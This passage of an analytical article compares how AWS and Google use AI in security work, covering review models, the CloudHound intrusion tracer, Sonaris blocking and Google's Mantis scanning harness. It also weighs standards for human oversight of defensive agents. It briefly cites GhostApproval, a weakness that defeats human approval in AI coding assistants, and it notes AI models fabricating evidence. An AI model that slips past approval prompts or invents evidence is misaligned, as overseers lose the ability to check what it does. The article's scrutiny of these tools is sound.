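In March 2024, Betz told CRN about three ways AWS was using generative AI internally. It condensed the large data sets that security experts have to review before making a decision, and recommended what to do. It answered security questions from AWS's developers. It also looked for hard-to-find vulnerabilities and suggested safer code, which he said was "already starting to take the load off my security teams". He was pleased with the pilots but gave no measurements.

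Betz gave more detail in a later interview for AWS's podcast. AWS's security operations centre watches for attacks around the clock, so engineers finishing a shift hand open cases to colleagues elsewhere in the world. They used to spend a lot of time writing notes for the next shift. Generative AI began taking the notes and summarising each case, and the incoming engineers looked up details only when they needed them. A summary can leave out an important detail, and Betz didn't say how often that happened.

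Developers used to wait hours or days for answers to security questions, even easy ones. Betz said AI tools now answered in seconds and security engineers took the questions that needed more thought. This only works if the tool correctly identifies the hard questions, because a developer who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask an engineer.

His most dramatic examples in that interview were about customers, so they don't show how much time AI saved his own teams. He said some customers' analysts had used CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant, to build tools in minutes that did hours of manual work in seconds. Other customers used it to check code as they wrote it, and their security reviews then turned up fewer problems.

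### Security reviews before launch

AWS checks every new service or feature for security problems before it launches. In *Everything starts with security*, Betz told the technology site TechRadar that everything AWS ships "goes through an intense security review", but he didn't mention AI doing any of the reviewing. Amazon's Steve Schmidt gave the detailed account in an interview with the publication Runtime that The Stack carried.

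Schmidt said his teams review thousands of applications a month. They read the code, study the design and work out how somebody might attack it. These reviews could add months to a project, and most teams can't launch until theirs is finished. Amazon brought in AI as follows:

1. It gathered its past reviews, including the software before and after each review and the changes that fixed the vulnerabilities.
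2. It trained large language models on those records.
3. The models look for similar problems in new applications.
4. They flag what they find for a person to review.

Senior engineers usually find more vulnerabilities than junior engineers because they have seen more mistakes. In AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025), Schmidt said the models let junior staff draw on what senior colleagues had written in earlier reviews. A model trained on those reviews is probably better at spotting the kinds of mistake Amazon has already caught than new kinds.

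AI has also added to the reviewers' work. On the re:Invent panel with Betz, Schmidt said Amazon had found more than a thousand generative AI applications in use or in development across the company. Amazon built a system to detect when developers call a generative AI model, so that the review teams know about new applications.

Schmidt said AI had "significantly accelerated" the reviews. Eric Brandwine, an engineer on Amazon's security team, was more cautious at re:Invent in December 2025, six months after Betz's successor took over. According to a machine-made transcript of the talk, published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Brandwine said Amazon had automated a few parts of the process well enough to show product teams the results directly. But most results still went to security engineers first because they "aren't good enough yet".

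Brandwine also said he rejects any claim about a model's accuracy based on a single number. His team measures both precision, the share of reported problems that are real, and recall, the share of real problems that the tool finds. Suppose an application has 100 flaws and a tool reports 50 problems, of which 45 are real. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 45% because it missed 55 flaws.

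Amazon accepts more false alarms when a security engineer will check the results. It insists on high precision when results go straight to developers, because they would soon stop trusting a tool that wasted their time. Brandwine didn't give either figure for the review tools.

### Tracing intruders

After a break-in, security engineers have to work out how the intruder got in and which machines they reached. The engineers may have to compare unfamiliar logs from computers whose clocks are out of sync. Schmidt told Runtime that generative AI had cut some of this work from hours to minutes.

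Brandwine described CloudHound, a tool that two Amazon security engineers built in 48 hours at an internal hackathon around mid-2024. Betz was at AWS then, though Brandwine didn't connect him with the tool. The prototype completed a training exercise in seven minutes for 91 cents, and scored better than Amazon's entry-level engineers. By December 2025, Amazon had turned it into a working service that matched its best engineers on the test exercises.

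To guard against fabricated claims, CloudHound requires its model to cite the log file, and the place in it, that supports each step it claims the intruder took. The model checks its own citations and tries again until they pass. An ordinary computer program then checks them again, and an engineer reads the report.

These checks catch invented evidence but not a compromised machine that the model missed, and an intruder who keeps control of one machine can start again from there. Brandwine said CloudHound also did well on real incidents "as best we can measure". This is a weaker claim than the test results because a real break-in has no known correct answers to compare against.

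### Blocking attacks without generative AI

The largest figures Betz gave at AWS, including the trillions of blocked probes, came from Sonaris, a system that relies little on generative AI. In 2017, AWS noticed more and more strangers scanning for customer storage that had accidentally been left public. The defences it built against them later became Sonaris.

Sonaris gets some of its information from the MadPot honeypots. Betz wrote on AWS's security blog in autumn 2024 that MadPot imitates hundreds of services and poses as customer accounts. Schmidt told Runtime that MadPot recorded about a billion interactions a day, while Betz's figure was more than 100 million. Betz and Schmidt may have been counting different things, or the network may have grown between their interviews.

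Sonaris combines MadPot's findings with data from AWS's own network and looks for anomalies in more than 200 billion events a minute. If AWS is confident that an internet address belongs to an attacker, Sonaris stops it from reaching customers. If the evidence is mixed, AWS may instead send customers a warning through GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, and leave the decision to them. Sonaris also uses models of normal activity to avoid blocking legitimate users.

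Betz wrote that Sonaris uses "heuristic, statistical, and machine learning algorithms". Machine learning is a form of AI, and Mithra, another internal AWS threat-intelligence tool, uses a neural network. But neither Betz nor Schmidt credited generative AI with the blocked attempts, and Schmidt spoke only of "automation". When the moderator of the AWS panel asked for the best way to improve security immediately, Betz recommended passkeys, which replace passwords, and Schmidt recommended patching.

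In his blog post, Betz reported that Sonaris had blocked 27 billion attempts to find open storage and nearly 2.7 trillion attempts to find vulnerable services over 12 months. These totals are higher than the ones he later repeated on the re:Invent panel, which covered an earlier 12 months. The totals don't show how many break-ins Sonaris prevented, because one attacker can make millions of attempts and most would probably have failed anyway.

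AWS also tested Sonaris by setting up two large groups of honeypots and protecting only one. In September 2024, Sonaris cut abuse attempts by 83%. This is the strongest measured result from Betz's time at AWS because it compares similar targets with and without Sonaris. However, it covers only one month, and the attempts that got through may have included the most skilful ones. Betz didn't say how often Sonaris blocked legitimate traffic.

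### Google's four steps

Betz's June 2026 newsletter divides Google's work into four steps: prepare, scan and prioritise, remediate, and monitor. Google also sells these steps to customers, and deSouza's July newsletter matched each one to Google products, such as Wiz for mapping a company's systems and CodeMender for writing fixes. This overlap makes it hard to tell exactly how much of Betz's account describes Google's own practice and how much is marketing.

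To prepare, Google first reduced the number of ways into its systems. Its security teams then built a shared framework for scanning, with access to code, maps of which programs depend on which, and a budget for AI use. Betz advised planning engineers' time in advance, since a scan that finds thousands of flaws creates a lot of work for the people who test and release the fixes.

For the scanning step, Betz ranks the security expert first, the harness second and the AI model third. The harness is the software around a model that gives it code, tools and context and checks its results. He told Poireault that his teams use several models because each has different strengths, and even the same model can give different answers to the same problem. A second model can also check the first one's findings.

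Google's Mantis is an example of a harness. Betz and Ruchi Shah, a senior director of security engineering, described how it works in their newsletter of 29 June. It summarises individual files, then directories, then the entire codebase. One agent uses the summaries to decide where flaws are most likely, and others read the code there. Further agents remove duplicates and challenge the findings. Mantis then tests an AI-written exploit in an isolated environment, and alerts developers only after checking that the flaw is exploitable.

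Betz and Shah wrote that naive AI scanning has a "true-positive rate" of under 7%. They appear to mean precision, the share of warnings that are real, since they were complaining about false alarms. They didn't give the equivalent figure for Mantis. Its exploit test should remove many false alarms, but it could also discard real flaws that the agent fails to exploit.

The under-7% figure supports Betz's view that the harness matters a great deal, but AWS's experience suggests that the model does too. Amy Herzog, his successor at AWS, wrote in the company's *Building AI defenses at scale* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found further problems in important AWS code that was already under continuous AI review. It also needed less guidance from engineers than earlier models. Neither company has published a test that changes the expert, the harness and the model one at a time,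 so Betz's ranking rests on his teams' experience.

### Fixing the biggest things first

Engineers normally release a change first where it would do the least harm if it went wrong. Betz recommends the opposite order for security fixes, starting with the code that has the biggest blast radius, meaning the code that would affect the most if it were faulty or compromised. His examples include BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, because a flaw there could expose many products at once.

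A bad fix to BoringSSL could also break many products at once, so Google needs reliable checks. In the process Betz and Shah describe, one agent reproduces the crash, another traces its cause and a third writes a fix. A fourth rebuilds the program and runs tests. If the fix passes, a human reviews it. Google can also roll back a change after release if the tests and the reviewer both miss a problem.

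Google also replaces some software that isn't worth repairing. It replaces minor outside components with its own code and uses AI to help rewrite critical software in languages that prevent common memory errors. Rewriting software this way can eliminate a whole class of vulnerabilities, although new code can bring new mistakes.

In the monitoring step, agents check that patches worked and look for settings that have drifted from Google's security standards. When they find a violation, the system automatically triggers AI agents to repair it. Betz and Shah mention human approval for code fixes but not for these repairs.

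Google also uses agents to review products before launch. The agents compare each design with more than 200 security requirements and flag high-risk cases for human engineers. They check against a written list instead of learning from past reviews as Amazon's models did, so it should be easier to see why they objected to something. If the agents mistake a risky product for a safe one, it may get little human attention. Betz and Shah don't say what share of launches people examine or how often the agents misjudge one.

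### Sixty seconds to understand, thirty to undo

In November 2026, Betz told Zorz that a person should be able to understand any defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. He presented this as a standard for how security teams will work and gave no evidence that Google's systems already meet it.

This standard is useful for actions that are easy to reverse, such as blocking an internet address, but less so when the action itself does lasting damage. If an agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's booking system, somebody may be able to restart it in 30 seconds, but the patients who couldn't book have still lost out.

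The number of decisions is another problem. An analyst who spends the full 60 seconds on each decision can check at most 60 an hour. If the agents make 6,000 an hour, a company would need 100 analysts to check them all, so in practice people would check only a sample or the riskiest ones.

Schmidt took a stricter position in June 2025. He pointed out that an AI model can give different answers to the same question, and said a skilled person must confirm that an action is right before the AI takes it. Betz now counts requiring human approval for every defensive action among the habits that have failed. Schmidt was also moving in this direction. He told Runtime that agents would soon take some actions alone within limits set by people.

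Human approval isn't a perfect safeguard either. deSouza's newsletter linked to Wiz research on GhostApproval, a weakness in AI coding assistants that defeats this protection. People can only decide well if the software shows them what they are really approving.

### What will junior analysts do?

Junior analysts have traditionally learned the job by working through alerts, most of which are harmless. Betz expects agents to take over that work and hand analysts the "final, verified conclusion" of an investigation. Junior analysts would then set strategy, decide how much risk to accept and verify what the agents did.

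This is a strange list of tasks for beginners. Betz described agreeing with the business on how much risk to accept as one of his main duties as CISO at AWS. Verifying an agent's conclusion is a more plausible junior task, but noticing what an investigation has missed also takes experience, which analysts used to get from handling the alerts.

Betz says future senior staff will learn by deciding how much freedom to give each agent and by attacking the agents in tests to see how they behave. That could be good training, especially if the tests include mistakes for the analysts to find. But he gave Zorz no example of anyone who had learned the job this way.

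Amazon's review models pass on senior engineers' knowledge to junior staff, which may help them learn. But CloudHound beat entry-level engineers at their own exercise when it was two days old, so a company might decide to hire fewer of them. Schmidt said in 2025 that the industry couldn't find enough skilled security people and that Amazon's staff were happier with less routine work. Neither Amazon nor Google has published figures on how AI has changed its hiring of junior analysts.

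### Which company has better evidence?

Betz has explained much more about how AI works inside Google than he did about AWS. Public descriptions of Google's process cover a flaw's path from the first scan to the human reviewer. Google has also released the core of Mantis as open source, so outsiders can try part of it. The best descriptions of AI at AWS come from Schmidt and Brandwine.

Amazon has published better measurements than Google. Besides the Sonaris and CloudHound tests, Herzog reported that AI had cut the average time engineers spend analysing security logs from six hours to seven minutes, though she didn't say whether the faster analysis was as accurate.

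Google's figures mostly measure activity or cost. Mantis's summaries cut the amount of text its models process by more than 85%, which makes scanning cheaper but doesn't show that Mantis finds more flaws. Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) reported in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* that agents scan every code change bound for Google's infrastructure and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. The second figure is closer to a security result, but we don't know how many of those vulnerabilities Google's older tools or human reviewers would have caught.

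Neither company has published the figures that would be most useful for judging its AI tools: how many false alarms its finished code-scanning tools raise, how many real flaws they miss, how many AI-written fixes broke something, and how many security incidents AI prevented. The last is hard to estimate because attackers' methods and the companies' own systems keep changing. The others are easier to measure. For example, Google could plant known flaws in test code and publish how many Mantis finds and how many false alarms it raises.
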